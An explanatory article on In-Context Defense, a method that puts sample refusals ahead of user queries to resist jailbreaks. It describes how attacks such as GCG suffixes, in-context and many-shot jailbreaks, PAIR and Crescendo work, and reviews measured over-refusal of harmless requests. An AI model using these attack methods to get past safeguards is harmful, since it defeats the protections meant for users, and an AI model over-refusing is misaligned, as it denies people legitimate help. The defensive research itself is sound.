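# In-Context Defense: Zeming Wei's proposal to protect language models with examples of refusal

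## What is In-Context Defense, and how does it work?

In-Context Defense (ICD) makes a chatbot harder to misuse by showing it examples of refusal. Before every message from a user, the operator inserts one or two short sample exchanges in which an assistant turns down a harmful request. ICD doesn't change the model itself, but relies on it to follow the examples. Zeming Wei, Yifei Wang and Yisen Wang proposed the technique in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023). The same paper introduced the opposite technique, In-Context Attack (ICA), which uses examples of compliance to get a model to answer harmful requests.

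### Aligned models, jailbreaks and in-context learning

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). After only its initial training, it will continue a request for dangerous instructions about as readily as a request for a poem. Developers therefore train it further on human feedback and sample conversations until it answers ordinary requests helpfully and refuses harmful ones. A model trained this way is called an aligned model. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

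Researchers have a fair idea why refusal training leaves gaps. Developers train a model to be both helpful and safe, and a clever prompt can make these goals conflict. The survey *Safeguarding large language models* traces this diagnosis to *Jailbroken*, a 2023 study led by Alexander Wei (unrelated to Zeming Wei). His team designed prompts based on the diagnosis, which succeeded at a high rate against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Safety training also covers a narrower range of inputs than general training. *RIB-Guard*, a paper on a later prompt defense, describes this as a mismatch between how far a model's capabilities generalize and how far its safety does. For example, a model may be able to interpret a request in a rare language but fail to refuse it when it should.

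People wrote most early jailbreaks by hand, using role-play scenarios, fake authorizations, and long preambles. In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues automated the process with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG uses a model's gradients, which measure how small changes in the input would shift the output, to find a string of tokens that an attacker can add to the end of a harmful request. This string, called an adversarial suffix, often looks like gibberish.

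GCG is a white-box attack because it computes gradients, which requires the model's weights. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Zou and colleagues computed suffixes on openly available models and then used them, with varying success, against closed commercial ones such as ChatGPT. Such transfer attacks alarmed people because they mean a company cannot protect a model simply by keeping its weights private.

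Image recognition had faced a similar problem for a decade, and the standard remedy was adversarial training, which generates attacks while the model trains and teaches it to withstand them. Wei had published a paper on adversarial training at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023. But the method is hard to apply to language models. A single GCG suffix can take hundreds of optimization steps, each of which tests many candidate strings, and a training run would need thousands of new suffixes. Many of the people who run chatbots also rent the underlying model from someone else and could not retrain it. So in the second half of 2023, many people wanted defenses that required little computation and left the model unchanged.

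ICD draws on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt with no change to its parameters. Suppose a prompt contains three film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth review with nothing after it. A capable model will supply the missing label, though nobody has told it what the task is. In symbols, the prompt begins with a set of demonstrations

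C = [x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ],

where each xᵢ is an input and each yᵢ the output that goes with it. The model then produces its answer to a new input x from the whole sequence [C, x], where otherwise it would have had x alone. Each demonstration is a "shot", and a prompt with two of them is a 2-shot prompt.

People had mostly used in-context learning to teach a model a task. Wei and colleagues used it to change how a model behaves on a task it already knows. Each of their examples, called a safe demonstration, pairs a harmful request with a refusal.

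### The procedure

The operator does most of the work once, before any user arrives:

1. Collect k harmful requests, x₁ to xₖ. The number is small, typically one or two.
2. Put each request to an aligned model in plain form, with no jailbreak attached, and keep the refusal that comes back. These refusals are y₁ to yₖ.
3. Whenever a user sends a query x, give the model the sequence [x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x] and return its answer to the user.

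The second step works because aligned models already refuse most harmful requests when someone asks outright, but fail when someone disguises the request. An operator can therefore collect refusals to plain requests from the model that needs protection and use them as examples to defend it against disguised ones. No human has to write the refusals, and the operator needs no labeled dataset.

With a neutral placeholder for the harmful request, a 1-shot prompt has this layout:

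[ *a harmful request*, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that.", *the user's query* ]

The sample request appears as a user message and the refusal as the assistant's reply. The real query follows as another user message. A 1-shot prompt therefore has three messages, and a 2-shot prompt has five. Nothing marks the sample exchange as staged, so the model processes it as an earlier part of the conversation.

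The examples are the same for everybody. A person who wants a bread recipe and a person who has pasted in a GCG suffix both get the identical refusal placed ahead of their message, and neither of them sees it. The sample requests therefore cannot be tailored to the attack, and they need not share a topic with it. The wager is that one refusal on one subject will make refusal likelier on others. (Wei later worked on a variant without this restriction: Wei's list of preprints includes a 2025 paper with Taiye Chen and others on "safety context retrieval", which looks up safety examples to suit the query.)

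ICD passes each query to the model whole, including any adversarial suffix, with no component to judge whether the query is dangerous or to block it. It therefore does none of the monitoring that Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe in a survey of protections against jailbreaks, which defines guardrails as external mechanisms that monitor and control a model's interactions. If the model refuses, the refusal comes from its own training, encouraged by the examples. This makes ICD simple to install but dependent on the underlying model, since the examples can do little for a model that hardly ever refuses. Later designers treated this dependence as a defect to fix. *RIB-Guard*, for instance, masks parts of a suspicious prompt and adds a separate component to estimate the remaining risk, expressly to rely less on the protected model's own alignment.

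### How ICD compares with other defenses of 2023

Several cheap defenses appeared within a few months of GCG, and they work at quite different points in the path from query to answer.

A perplexity filter takes advantage of the fact that GCG suffixes look like gibberish. For a query of n tokens, a language model computes

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) ),

which is low for ordinary prose and high for strings that no one would write. The operator picks a threshold and rejects whatever exceeds it. This catches raw suffixes well. It does nothing about a jailbreak in fluent English, whose perplexity is unremarkable.

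Erase-and-check targets the suffix more directly. It deletes tokens from the end of the query one at a time and runs a safety classifier on the original and on every shortened copy. If the classifier flags any of them as harmful, the operator rejects the query. This method comes with a guarantee. If the attacker has added a suffix of at most d tokens and the method erases up to d, one of the shortened copies is exactly the plain harmful request, so the method catches the attack whenever the classifier would have caught that request. This takes d + 1 checks per query, and many more if the attacker may insert tokens anywhere in the text. Each extra check also increases the chance of rejecting an innocent query.

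RAIN (Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference) intervenes while the model is generating its answer. The model writes a few tokens, then rates its own text for harmfulness. If the rating is poor, RAIN rewinds and tries another continuation.

Self-Reminder is the method most similar to ICD. It wraps the user's query in a written instruction to answer responsibly, while ICD gives the model examples of refusal.

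These methods differ in how much of the system an operator has to control, and in how much work they add:

| Defense | What the operator must control | Extra work for each query |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | A language model with readable token probabilities (it can be a separate, smaller one) | One scoring pass over the query |
| Erase-and-check | A safety classifier | One check for each shortened copy |
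| RAIN | The protected model's decoding, meaning how it chooses tokens | Repeated writing, rating and rewinding |
| Self-Reminder | The text around the query, including the system message (the operator's standing instructions) | A short instruction to read |
| ICD | The messages that come before the query | k short exchanges to read |

ICD is relatively easy to deploy because it works through the ordinary conversation interface and doesn't change the model's parameters, decoding or system message. RAIN is harder to deploy because it has to rewind the model, which customers who rent one through a commercial interface usually can't do. Self-Reminder is about as easy to use as ICD. Anyone who can insert a sample exchange can nearly always insert a sentence of instruction too, so the choice between them depends on which works better. A perplexity filter is also easy to set up, since it can run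 entirely outside the protected model, but ICD has broader scope because its design doesn't assume that an attack will look strange.

Wei and colleagues claim that their method works with any model, takes little compute, and does not harm normal use. These claims are of different kinds and do not all need the same support.

An operator can add ICD to almost any chat model, since a model that can process a conversation can process two more exchanges. Whether it will protect every model has to be tested, and its dependence on existing refusal training gives some reason for doubt. ICD should require little extra computation, since a couple of brief exchanges add little to the length of most prompts. The exchanges also never change, so a server can process them once and reuse the result.

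The riskiest claim is that the defense is harmless. When someone asks for a bread recipe, the model receives a conversation in which what appears to be the same user has just asked for something terrible and been refused. Ideally, the model would still treat the new question on its merits. But the method relies on an earlier refusal making a later one more likely, and it would be surprising if that effect were limited to harmful requests. The greatest concern is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, on questions that merely sound dangerous, which a test on everyday questions could miss.

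### The paper and its versions

Zeming Wei, the lead author, studied at Peking University's School of Mathematical Sciences and was a visiting student at the University of California, Berkeley, from August to December 2023. Wei says this research focuses on the trustworthiness of AI, particularly interpretability, robustness to adversarial inputs and the safety of generative models.

The first version of the ICD paper went online on October 10, 2023, in the middle of the Berkeley visit and less than three months after GCG. Wei announced it in a link post of the same title on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. Two revisions followed, on May 4 and May 25, 2024. By then Ang Li and Yichuan Mo had joined the original three authors.

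The revisions changed the paper's substance as well as its author list. The October 2023 abstract reports the experimental finding that a few demonstrations can raise or lower the chance of a jailbreak. The revised abstract adds "theoretical insights" into how so few examples could have this effect. Results reported for ICD may therefore come from different versions of the paper, so anyone comparing them needs to check the version.

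In mid-2025, when the paper had more than 200 citations, Wei still listed it as a preprint. It appeared in 2026 in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, a leading journal for computer vision and machine learning. Mo's *Publications* page gives that journal and year, as does a bibliographic record whose identifier has IEEE's prefix. Mo's entry also includes the remark "Adopted at scale by Anthropic" (the company that makes the Claude models). This is weak evidence that anyone uses ICD in a deployed system, because the entry includes no product name or supporting document.

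Wei and colleagues' claims for the method became much stronger over these years. In the 2024 abstract they hoped to open "new avenues" for improving safety. In the journal abstract they say that their experiments across multiple models, datasets and attacks show the value of the two techniques for testing models and as "robust safeguards for real-world deployment". To hold up in deployment, a defense must work against attackers who know it is there.

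## How well did it work in the authors' own tests, and what did it cost?

Wei and colleagues found that, on some models, ICD stopped nearly every GCG suffix that an attacker had computed without the defense in place. It stopped far fewer when the attacker took the defense into account. The drawbacks they measured were mostly small, but they did not measure over-refusal, which seems to be the method's most likely drawback. The figures here come from the three preprint versions of October 2023 to May 2024. Every model in those tests dates from 2023, so the results may not hold for later ones.

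### The test setup

The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a collection of 520 one-sentence instructions that Zou and colleagues published along with GCG. A typical entry is a request for a tutorial, script or plan for something illegal. Wei and colleagues gave such requests to several small open chat models and to GPT-4, and reported the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

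The small models differ in how much safety training they had. Academics made Vicuna by training Meta's Llama on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared, so it learned most of its refusals from ChatGPT's. Meta trained the chat version of Llama-2 directly and heavily to refuse. The tests also covered Alibaba's QWen and, in the paper's second version, Falcon, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi.

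Wei and colleagues judged whether an attack had succeeded by searching each answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". They counted an answer with none of these phrases as a successful attack. This method is fast but crude, because it counts a page of nonsense as a successful jailbreak and an answer that apologizes and then complies as a refusal.

The second kind of error is a particular worry with ICD. The defense shows the model an assistant turn that opens with an apology, and the model may copy the apology without refusing. A phrase search would count every such answer as a refusal. The third version of the paper addresses this by adding human checks and a judge model, which is a second language model that reads the answer and rates whether it is harmful. Its figures are therefore more trustworthy than those in the first version.

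In the third version, Wei and colleagues still took the safe demonstrations from AdvBench, the same collection that supplied the test requests. AdvBench entries are short, blunt commands, and many cover the same few subjects, so the model is shown a refusal of one request and then tested on a similar one. Such a test can't show that ICD works when the two requests have little in common, as it is meant to.

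### Attacks prepared without the defense

The strongest results are for transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes a GCG suffix with no safe demonstrations in the prompt. The tester then sends the finished attack to a model whose prompt includes the demonstrations.

| Version | Attack | Model | ASR without ICD | ASR with ICD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (October 2023) | GCG, first test | Vicuna | 91% | 6% |
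| 1 | GCG, second test | Vicuna | 96% | 0% |
| 3 (May 2024) | GCG | Vicuna | 60% | 4% |
| 3 | GCG | Llama-2 | 21% | 0% |
| 3 | GCG | QWen | 35% | 21% |
| 3 | PAIR | Vicuna | 59% | 48% |

In version 1, two example refusals, perhaps a hundred words in all, cut the share of requests Vicuna answered from more than nine in ten to almost none. The baseline in version 3 is lower, at 60% compared with 91% and 96% in version 1, so something about the attack, the model or the scoring had changed. The defense still reduced the number of successful attacks by more than nine-tenths.

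ICD protected QWen less well than the other models. It removed only two-fifths of the successful attacks, and attacks still succeeded on the defended QWen about as often as on the undefended Llama-2. ICD relies heavily on a model's refusal training, but the models with the most of that training did not always benefit most. Successful attacks on Llama-2 dropped to zero, as that reliance would suggest, but Vicuna gained more than any other model despite having little safety training of its own. An operator could not have predicted from these models' reputations which of them ICD would protect.

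The PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) attack uses a second language model to reword a harmful request repeatedly, in ordinary sentences, until the target answers. ICD did little against it, reducing the share of requests Vicuna answered from 59% to 48%.

The defense's results against GCG and PAIR differ on the same model, perhaps partly because GCG suffixes are easier to disrupt. A GCG suffix fits one exact prompt and tends to be brittle. Adding two exchanges at the front of the conversation changes the context for every token that follows, which may spoil the suffix whatever the exchanges are about. Some of the fall from 60% to 4% could therefore come from the mere presence of extra text. Researchers could test this by putting harmless sample exchanges, about bread recipes for instance, in the same place and counting how many suffixes still work. PAIR's fluent rewordings don't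 depend on such exact tuning, so the PAIR result may be closer to the effect of the refusals themselves.

Another possible reason for the poor result is that PAIR's rewordings no longer look like AdvBench requests. The demonstrations show a model refusing a blunt demand, and a request wrapped in a plausible story is not obviously the same kind of request. Both explanations could be true, and both should worry an operator, because people who try to jailbreak chatbots by hand also write fluent prose.

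The third version also tests Self-Reminder, a rival defense that uses a written instruction, against the same GCG and PAIR attacks. Self-Reminder is the right rival to include, because any method looks better than it is when compared only with no defense. But the results are weak evidence about which defense is better, since the inventors of In-Context Defense ran the tests themselves. Other groups later compared the two side by side.

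In the first version of the paper, Wei and colleagues warned against "over-optimism about AI safety" and said that stronger attacks might still succeed. They were far less cautious in the later journal abstract.

### Attacks prepared with the defense in place

Adaptive attacks are stronger than transfer attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker searches for a suffix that works when added to the harmful request alone, but the defended model also receives the safe demonstrations before the request. An adaptive attacker includes the demonstrations in the prompt from the start of the search. The gradients then reflect the influence of the refusals and steer the search toward suffixes that overcome it.

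The third version of the paper reports that ICD lowered the average success rate of adaptive GCG from 65% to 40%. The attack still succeeded 75% of the time on Vicuna with two demonstrations in place, whereas Vicuna had answered only 4% of requests in the transfer test. Nearly all the protection ICD seemed to give Vicuna therefore depended on the attacker not having prepared for it.

Results varied widely between models. GCG needs a model's weights, so the average excludes GPT-4. If it weights Vicuna, Llama-2 and QWen equally, the attack success rates for Llama-2 and QWen must have been a little over 20% between them. ICD may have been a real obstacle on those two models even to an attacker who knew about it, but it was a minor one on Vicuna.

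A defender should care more about the results against adaptive attacks, because once an operator has chosen the demonstrations, an attacker can study the defended model for as long as they like and write a new suffix to get past it. Earlier defenses in image recognition had looked strong because nobody had seriously tried to break them. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Using attacks designed for each defense, they broke six completely and a seventh in part.

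The adaptive attacker is a danger to an operator who offers a service built on an open model. Someone who has downloaded Vicuna has no need to defeat ICD, since they can run the model without it. But an attacker can also download the model behind a service, put likely demonstrations in front of a request, compute a suffix on their own computer, and send the request with that suffix to the service. This requires the operator's demonstrations or a good guess at them. Guessing is easy if the operator uses examples from a published paper, and harder if they write new ones and keep them private. How much harder depends on whether a suffix that defeats one pair of refusals also defeats another.

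Transfer results still have some value because most people who misuse chatbots copy a jailbreak that somebody else wrote, and few will run hundreds of optimization steps to adapt it. A defense that stops old suffixes from working is useful against them, at least until someone publishes new ones.

The adaptive figure for Vicuna with two demonstrations also changed between versions of the paper, from 65% on May 4, 2024, to 75% on May 25. GCG picks its candidate tokens partly at random, so repeated runs can give different results, and a change in the scoring could have a similar effect. The ten-point difference is a reasonable guide to how precise these numbers are. It is far too small to explain the drop from 60% to 4%, but it is about as large as the drop from 59% to 48% under PAIR.

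### ICD against the authors' own attack

Wei and colleagues also tested ICD against ICA, their own attack. In this test, the prompt contains both the operator's examples of refusal and the attacker's examples of compliance.

Two safe demonstrations cut the success rate of a 1-shot attack from 8% to 1%, but that of a 10-shot attack only from 87% to 56%. The ratio of refusals to harmful examples is two to one in the first case and one to five in the second. The 1-shot result is also less impressive than it looks, because that attack rarely succeeded even without the defense.

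The main difficulty is that the attacker chooses how many examples to send. Many-shot jailbreaks, which appeared in 2024, take this much further by filling a long prompt with harmful exchanges, sometimes hundreds of them. The attacker only has to lengthen one prompt, but an operator who responded with more refusals would have to add them to every user's query, including harmless ones. The extra refusals would probably also make the model warier of harmless questions. This favors the attacker unless each refusal influences the model much more than each example of compliance, and two refusals were not enough against ten examples of compliance.

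### What the defense cost

A model that refused everything would score a perfect 0% in all of these tests, so the claim that ICD is useful depends as much on the tests of ordinary performance as on the attacks. Wei and colleagues measured running time and used two standard benchmarks, GLUE and MT-Bench.

The added running time is the easiest of ICD's drawbacks to accept. The first version of the paper reports a running time less than twice that of the undefended model, the second an increase of 5 to 12%, and the third an increase of 1 to 2%. All of these are tolerable for most operators, and the latest is negligible. A small increase is to be expected, because a model reads its prompt far faster than it writes its answer.

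GLUE is a collection of short language tasks from 2018, such as judging whether a film review is favorable or whether two sentences mean the same thing. In the second version, Falcon's GLUE score fell from 59.4 to 53.5 with ICD. That is a loss of about a tenth on harmless questions, which counts against the claim that the defense does not hurt normal use. The two examples of refusal seem to have distracted a weak model from simple tasks.

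Falcon does not appear in the third version, which came out three weeks later. The reason may be ordinary, since authors often replace older models when they revise a paper. But anyone who reads only the latest preprint will miss the worst side effect that Wei and colleagues recorded. Anyone planning to use ICD on a small or weakly trained model should look at the Falcon result first.

MT-Bench is closer to everyday use. It consists of 80 two-part conversations on writing, reasoning, mathematics, coding and similar subjects, and a judge model grades the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4's score rose from 8.89 to 9.24 with ICD. Two examples of refusal are unlikely to have made GPT-4 better at mathematics or prose. The rise is more likely due to chance, since scores vary somewhat between runs when there are only 80 conversations and a language model grades them. If chance can raise the score by a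 third of a point, it could also hide a real loss of that size. The result does rule out serious damage to GPT-4's ordinary conversation.

Neither benchmark tests for over-refusal. GLUE covers tasks such as classifying film reviews and recognizing paraphrases, and MT-Bench includes requests for things like travel articles and short programs. Even an overly cautious model would refuse hardly any of these. ICD could make a model refuse harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer, without changing either score.

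On the models Wei and colleagues tried, ICD took little compute to run and usually did not harm answers to questions that no one would think of refusing. Their measurements don't show whether it makes models refuse safe questions that sound dangerous. XSTest, a set of such questions, was suitable for testing this and came out in August 2023, two months before the first version of the paper. Wang (2026) later included XSTest in a study of how few-shot examples interact with written safety instructions, which found that the examples strengthen some instructions and weaken others.

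## How has it fared when other papers compared against it?

Other researchers have mostly used ICD as a baseline for judging new defenses. It usually does better than no defense but worse than the one the paper proposes. The second result is weak evidence against ICD by itself, because researchers tune their own defense but run the others as they find them, and they choose how many sample refusals ICD gets. Comparisons between ICD and the other baselines are more informative, since the testers had no favorite among them, and so are the cases in which adding refusals made something worse.

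### Wei's own replacement

Wei himself has tried to improve on the fixed examples. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, argue that a fixed set of refusals leaves a model open to new kinds of jailbreak. Their alternative keeps a large store of refusals and picks the ones that best match each incoming message. It works as follows:

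1. The operator fills a store with harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. The tests began with 50,000 plain requests, with no jailbreak attached.
2. When someone reports a new jailbreak, the operator applies it to a batch of harmful requests, gets a safe answer to each from a well-protected model, and adds the pairs to the store. The tests used 100 pairs for each new jailbreak.
3. When a user sends a message, an embedding model converts it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The system compares this vector with those of the stored requests and fetches the closest few, typically four.
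4. The protected model receives the fetched examples along with the user's message and writes its answer.

ICD amounts to the same procedure with a store so small that every user gets the same examples.

Taiye Chen and colleagues compared the two methods, along with Self-Reminder, on small versions of Llama-3.1, QWen2.5 and Mistral. A judge model scored the answers. These are the average attack success rates across the three models:

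| Attack | No defense | Self-Reminder | ICD | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG transfer | 34.9% | 11.0% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| ICA with 50 examples | 45.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% | 7.4% |
| PAIR | 33.3% | 21.9% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
| TAP (a relative of PAIR that explores several rewordings at once) | 29.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% | 10.1% |
| Translation into Marathi | 13.3% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| ReNeLLM (hides the request inside a routine task) | 58.3% | 30.0% | 20.3% | 9.7% |
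| Skeleton Key (argues the model out of its rules first) | 53.4% | 39.5% | 40.8% | 20.4% |

Retrieval did best against every attack, but the comparison favors it in two ways. For translation, ReNeLLM and Skeleton Key, the store already held 100 examples of the jailbreak under test, while ICD had none. Those results show how much it helps to have seen a jailbreak before, but an operator would have no examples of a new one on the day it appears. The retrieval prompt also wraps its examples in an instruction to answer safely and ethically, similar to Self-Reminder's, so some of retrieval's lead may come from using an instruction and examples together. Giving ICD the same instruction would have shown whether it does.

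The comparison between ICD and Self-Reminder is more useful, since neither is the method the paper promotes. Wei and colleagues had put ICD ahead in their 2024 preprint. In the new paper, the two are within about a point of each other on five of the seven attacks, and ICD has a large lead only on ReNeLLM. A poor setup of ICD probably doesn't explain this, because Wei is joint first author of the new paper.

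On QWen, ICD raised the success rate of Skeleton Key from 42.9% to 48.0%. With about 100 test prompts, that is only five more successes, which could be chance, but ICD gave no protection. Taiye Chen and colleagues also tried ICD with examples in which the model refuses a ReNeLLM-style request, to see whether refusing one kind of disguised request would carry over to another. It did not carry over to Skeleton Key, which succeeded 42.5% of the time on average, slightly more often than with ICD's ordinary examples. This counts against ICD's central assumption that a refusal of one request makes a model more likely to refuse quite different ones.

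Retrieval takes much more memory and time than ICD. The embedding model needs 29 gigabytes of graphics memory. On a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, total running time rose from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds with four examples. The search accounted for 13.3 seconds of the increase. The rest came from the longer prompts, which slowed the protected model by about 40%, compared with the 1 to 2% that Wei and colleagues had reported for ICD. Multiple-choice answers are short, so reading the prompt takes up an unusually large share of the time. Because the examples change with every message, a server cannot process them once and reuse the result.

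Retrieval might also increase over-refusal. If someone asks how to kill a process on a computer, the closest matches in the store could be refusals of requests about killing people. The paper does not test for this.

### Earlier comparisons with written instructions

*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) had already compared ICD with Self-Reminder, using both as baselines for a defense that changes how a model chooses the first few tokens of its answer. On one model, Vicuna, Self-Reminder did better than ICD against five of six jailbreaks. Neither helped against the sixth, a nested-fiction attack called DeepInception, which succeeded every time.

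In Xu and colleagues' tests, GCG still succeeded 70% of the time on Vicuna with ICD in place, compared with 4% in Wei and colleagues' last preprint. Xu and colleagues used stronger suffixes, which worked on the undefended model 100% of the time instead of 60%. They released a single collection of attack prompts, so they probably did not prepare new attacks against each defense. Their scoring cannot explain the gap either, because they searched answers for stock refusal phrases, which would, if anything, make ICD look better. The near-total protection in the original transfer tests seems to have depended on the particular suffixes.

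The ranking was reversed on Llama-2. ICD reduced the success rate of all six jailbreaks to 0%, while Self-Reminder, which uses an instruction instead of examples, still let through 14% of PAIR attacks and 4% of DeepInception attacks. SafeDecoding, Xu and colleagues' own method, let through 4% of PAIR attacks.

Xu and colleagues had no connection with ICD, which makes their results valuable. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (2024), a paper on another prompt defense, does have a connection, since its acknowledgments list grants to Wei and Yisen Wang.

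### Long prompts and long conversations

ICD does worst when the attacker can write a long prompt. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested it against a prompt containing 205 harmful exchanges, probably on Claude 2.0, their default model. ICD reduced the attack's success rate on requests involving deception only from 61% to 54%, while a written warning closely related to Self-Reminder reduced it to 2%. They found a similar pattern with shorter attacks.

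Their paper is mainly about the attack, so they had little reason to favor one defense over another. But the warning went both before and after the incoming prompt, while ICD's refusals went only before it, with 205 harmful exchanges between them and the final request. So the warning may have worked better because of its position as much as because it was an instruction.

(This paper also suggests another reading of the remark "Adopted at scale by Anthropic" on Mo's publications page. The corresponding author worked at Anthropic, and many-shot jailbreaking extends the short attack that Wei and colleagues called ICA. What Anthropic took up "at scale" may have been the attack.)

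Two years later, ICD did about as badly on newer models. Kejia Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present SafeEnd in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. SafeEnd puts one refusal after the user's message instead of before it. They tested ICD against many-shot jailbreaks and against attacks that unfold over several turns, such as Crescendo, which starts with innocent questions and escalates. They gave ICD ten examples, several times as many as its inventors usually used.

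On Llama-3.1, ICD reduced the success rate of many-shot jailbreaks from 63.5% to 55.0% on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. On GPT-4o, it reduced Crescendo's success rate on AdvBench from 100% to 99%.

Kejia Chen and colleagues report two of these figures inconsistently. They label the 63.5% as the result for 32 harmful examples, but elsewhere they give it as Llama-3.1's peak, reached at 64. They also give QWen's 39.5% as the result for 32 examples, but elsewhere they say the rate rose from 22.0% at 32 examples to 39.5%. Their main table probably gives the highest rate for each model across all the lengths they tried.

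ICD's results in this paper are also oddly uniform. It removed between 12% and 16% of the successful attacks in all sixteen tests on the two open models, although the attacks work in quite different ways. In Taiye Chen's tests its effect ranged from large to nonexistent, and in SafeDecoding it stopped every attack on one model and few on another. The uniformity here is hard to explain. Anil and colleagues' work supports the conclusion that ICD does little against long attacks, but this paper's exact percentages deserve less trust.

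### Moving the refusal to the end

Kejia Chen and colleagues also tested whether the position of a refusal matters. They placed their single example at the start of the prompt, in the middle of the attack, or after the final request. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3.1 for each position, for no defense, and for ICD's ten examples.

| Defense | Many-shot, HarmBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
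|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 77.0% | 74.8% | 86.2% |
| ICD, ten refusals | 55.0% | 66.0% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| One refusal at the start | 58.0% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 80.3% |
| One refusal in the middle | 42.5% | 55.8% | 51.2% | 63.0% |
| One refusal at the end | 4.2% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

With the refusals at the start, as ICD's design requires, using ten instead of one improved the results by only three to six percentage points. Moving a single refusal to the end improved them by more than fifty. Wei and colleagues had suggested that an operator could place the examples after the conversation, but they did not test this version, which on these figures would have been much stronger.

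An ICD prompt ends with the user's message, which the model then answers. A SafeEnd prompt, however, ends with an assistant's refusal of a different request, so the model has no obvious cue to go back and answer the user. The paper's appendix includes the example, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a two-sentence refusal, but does not explain how the model returns to the real query. If the model just continued from the refusal, a judge would mark nearly every answer as safe, and attack success rates of exactly 0% would be easy to get.

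Something must prevent that, because the defended models still did well on ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1's score on school arithmetic problems fell only from 78.1 to 77.8. Perhaps the software puts the example inside the user's message, or repeats the query afterward. Anyone copying the method would need to know which. The paper also doesn't test the method against an attacker who knows about the final refusal and writes a prompt to get around it. ICD's protection of Vicuna had collapsed in that kind of test.

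### Adding examples to a safety instruction

Most deployed chatbots already have a system message, often with a line about safety, so an operator who installs ICD will usually be adding examples to an instruction, and the two may not combine well. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, tested this with a role-based prompt ("You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant") and a task-based prompt ("Your task is to provide helpful, accurate, and safe responses"). They added three examples to each and measured what share of the answers to jailbreaks were safe.

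Wang and colleagues' main finding is that adding examples improves role-based prompts by up to 4.5 percentage points and weakens task-based prompts by up to 21.2. The gain came from examples of refusals, but the 21.2-point loss came from a separate set of ordinary exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France.

The results for refusals are closer to what an ICD user would get:

| Model | Role-based prompt alone | With three refusals | Task-based prompt alone | With three refusals |
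|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 94.9% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 82.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95.5% | 97.7% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 94.6% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode | 90.8% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 61.5% |

Higher scores are better in this table. Adding examples of refusal made three of the five models safer with a role-based prompt, but made four of the five less safe with a task-based one. The worst results came from Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, where the model writes out its thinking before it answers, and the examples made it less safe with either prompt. This is a concern for using ICD today because reasoning models are now common and ICD's original tests did not include any.

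Wang and colleagues' claim that examples help role-based prompts depends on leaving out one of the five models. They report an average gain of 2.2 points for refusals without the reasoning model, which they include in the average for task-based prompts. With all five models, the average is a loss of 0.9 points. Their averages across four benchmarks are negative for both kinds of prompt, and results vary so much between models that an average would not help an operator much.

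The study shows that adding refusals to a safety instruction can make a model less safe. With a task-based prompt, Qwen-7B-Chat was safe 96.5% of the time. Adding three refusals lowered that to 82.9%, not far above the 79.0% it scored with no defense. The study did not test examples without an instruction, so it does not measure ICD alone.

### Over-refusal

Wei and colleagues did not measure whether ICD makes a model refuse harmless requests. Later papers suggest that it can, and that the problem is worst on the models ICD protects best.

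SafeDecoding gave the first sign that ICD might make a model refuse too much. With ICD, which had stopped every attack on Llama-2, that model's score on MT-Bench, a test of everyday conversation, fell from 6.38 to 3.96 out of 10. Vicuna, which ICD protected poorly, rose slightly from 6.70 to 6.81. Wei and colleagues had also reported a small gain on MT-Bench, but they tested GPT-4. Xu and colleagues suggest that oversensitivity explains the losses that several defenses caused on Llama-2. Some of ICD's perfect scores on Llama-2 may therefore reflect the model refusing too much.

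ICD seems to reduce the quality of newer models' answers less. In Kejia Chen's tests, ten examples lowered MT-Bench scores by only 0.2 or 0.3 points on each of four models, but ICD hardly protected those models. The same paper also uses XSTest, the set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, but it gives results only for SafeEnd and a defense that retrains the model, not for ICD.

Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2026) provide the clearest measurement in *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations*. They gave examples of refusal to two versions of Llava-Med, an open model that answers questions about medical images, and asked both versions harmful questions, such as how to use a scan for insurance fraud, and ordinary clinical ones. They drew the examples at random from a pool for each query, so the method was not quite ICD, but the principle is the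 same.

| Refusals in the prompt | v1: harmful questions answered | v1: ordinary questions refused | v1.5: harmful questions answered | v1.5: ordinary questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 2.1% | 61.5% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 30.6% | 44.8% | 4.4% |
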